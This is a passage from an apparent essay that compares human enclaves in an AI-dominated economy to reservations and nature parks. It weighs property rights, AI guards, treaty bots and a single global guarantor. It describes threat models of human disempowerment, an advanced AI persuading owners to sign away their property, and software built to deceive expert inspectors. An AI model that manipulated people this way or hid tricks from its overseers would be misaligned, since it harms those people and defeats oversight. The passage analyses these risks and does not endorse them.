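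The reservations support this objection. While the American government was opening "surplus" tribal land to outsiders, property rights were still secure in general, and settlers could rely on the law to protect their own farms. Assadi replies to a similar example, the removal of the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s, by questioning whether it served American interests, since it made other tribes less willing to trust American promises and worsened later wars. That may be right, but the Cherokee still lost their land. Assadi attributes the loss partly to a shortage of police to keep settlers out, a problem that many park managers would recognize.

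Assadi also accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else, or if AIs can coordinate so well that they don't need existing property law. The argument is strongest if many different AIs join the economy gradually and come to depend on the same courts as people do. Policies that slow AI development could therefore strengthen property rights and also allow more time for safety research.

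People could also lose their property legally. *on owning galaxies*, another LessWrong post, argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could persuade owners to sign everything away in a valid contract. A ban on selling to outsiders would guard against this better than a right to refuse, since the AI could talk owners out of refusing. But the ban would make it harder for owners to borrow, as on trust land.

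One reply to the post describes a better outcome. If AIs reliably follow written instructions to obey the law, the existing system of property could survive, partly because the people in charge of AI would be rich and would not want to abolish it. In that case, other people would again be the greatest danger to an enclave.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that people might survive without property rights, because keeping them alive would take few resources. Its author compares humanity to an endangered species. Modern societies try to save species when doing so requires little sacrifice, and AIs that cared about people even slightly might spare them a tiny share of the universe's resources. One commenter calls this balance very fragile, since a little less concern would mean extinction and a little more would give people a real share of power. An enclave that relied on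 such concern would have the same flaw as a park that depends on a distant donor, because the people inside could do nothing if the AIs or the donor lost interest.

### AI as guard, intruder and agent

Human guards are expensive, and some take bribes. AI could make monitoring much cheaper, and Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if governments could control them, would not be corrupt or build up power of their own. In Indonesia, such officials might have stopped illegal loggers at several points, since the loggers needed district staff to overlook false transport papers.

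But detecting an offense is only part of enforcement. Brazil's satellites kept finding illegal clearings while the government let much of the punishment lapse. Cheap monitoring would help a government that already wanted to protect an enclave, but would do little to persuade one that didn't. Machines that both detected and punished offenses could make enforcement less dependent on the government's willingness to punish, but people would then have to trust the machines.

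Replacing ten human guards with ten copies of one AI could also give the guards a shared weakness. Ten rangers have different weaknesses, so a poacher who bribes one must still get past the others, but anyone who found a way to fool one copy of the AI could fool them all. Using AI systems from several rival developers would reduce this risk, though those systems might still share flaws if the developers trained them on similar data.

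Rivals who did not trust each other's guards could build one together. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses such "treaty bots" and gives an example of what could go wrong. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert judges but secretly cheated. The winning program could identify an object as a nuclear weapon when it contained very little nuclear material, which would let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had. If experts can miss a trick in a short program written by a person, they could more easily miss one in a large AI system.

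An AI guard would also weaken a protection that people now take for granted, which is that soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd or evict a village. Kulveit and colleagues consider this discretion an important check on governments, and an automated force might not have it. The Baka who were abused at Odzala would have gained from guards who never lost their tempers, but perfectly obedient guards would also enforce an unjust boundary.

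People in an enclave might respond by hiring their own AI agents to watch for threats, read contracts and argue with officials. This would make them harder to trick into a sale. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that such agents would help only at the margin, because companies and states are powerful actors too. They pursue their own goals and would have their own AI agents, probably with more computing power.

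Even honest and independent guards would have trouble detecting when a machine had done work reserved for humans. A satellite photograph can reveal a mine, but not whether a person or a machine wrote a legal opinion. Inspectors could read private conversations between therapists and clients, though many clients would consider that worse than the offense. Business records offer a less intrusive test. If a therapist can see about 30 clients a week and bills for 300, the state has good reason to investigate. AI could search such records cheaply, which makes rules about quantities easier to enforce than rules about how carefully a person thought.

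### The case for one guarantor

If rival authorities are the problem, a single authority over all of them looks like the solution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and again in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that long-term competition can push a population toward terrible outcomes that nobody chose. He argues that a single top-level decision-maker, which he calls a singleton, could prevent this by changing which traits competition rewards. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, and it could leave most daily decisions to others.

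Assadi describes how farmers gradually displaced hunter-gatherers from most good land, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker. Farming fed more people per hectare, and the larger groups usually won fights over territory. No hunter-gatherer band could have stopped this by refusing to farm. A human enclave next to an AI economy would be in a similar position if nobody restrained its neighbors.

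Assadi identifies three conditions that could free people from such pressure, and each has a parallel in conservation. A world government could forbid the harmful competition, as Brazil's federal government suppressed clearing across nine states. Independent countries could cooperate without such a government, as the Himalayan councils manage forests with little help from the state. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean long had that advantage because farmers could not reach them by sea, and remote parks have it now.

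If at least one of these conditions is necessary, the chance that competition will determine the future is at least

a × b × c

where a is the chance that no world government forms, b is the chance that strong cooperation then fails too, and c is the chance that defense has no strong advantage either. If each were 60 percent, the result would be 22 percent. Assadi offers no estimate, but the formula shows how confident someone would have to be about at least one of the conditions to dismiss the danger.

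Independent countries have cooperated successfully before, as when most governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi also cites the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots, moved one place along each day, and checked on each other without any outside authority. But the fishers shared one harbor and had similar boats, while countries in an AI race could differ enormously in power and might be unable to verify what the others were doing.

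The gatekeeper example gives a rough test for when a single guarantor is better. If ten rivals each have a 1 percent chance a year of opening the whole enclave, the chance that at least one does so that year is 9.6 percent. Replacing them with one guarantor lowers the risk unless that guarantor is almost ten times as likely to open the enclave as each rival was. A global authority could pass this test without being especially virtuous, because no competitor could profit from its restraint.

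The test leaves out what happens after a failure. Under a single world government, as Bostrom writes, "all the eggs are in one basket." When one country among many fails, its people can leave, other countries can intervene, and successful neighbors provide a model for reform. Brazil's forest recovered some protection because voters could choose a different government, and the court that protected Indigenous land claims did not answer to the president. If a world government controlled the courts and elections, no outside rival could correct it.

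A world government might also be hard to remove. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that avoiding all change would help it stay in power. Bostrom also thinks surveillance and other technology could make a singleton permanent. He suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies inside it to reduce the danger.

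Authority could also be split by task. One global body could set minimum limits on industry, so that no country gained by opening its preserves first. Opening a preserve would require the consent of that body, the national government and the residents, but any one of the three could call in inspectors to stop an intrusion. In the gatekeeper example, requiring ten consents raised the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent even when half the risk was shared. Three consents would do nearly as well under the same assumptions, because the shared risk would already cause almost all the failures.

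But like other strong safeguards, this arrangement would make mistakes harder to correct. A government that avoided all change might keep every preserve intact for centuries and still leave the residents, like elephants in a well-guarded park, with no say over their lives.
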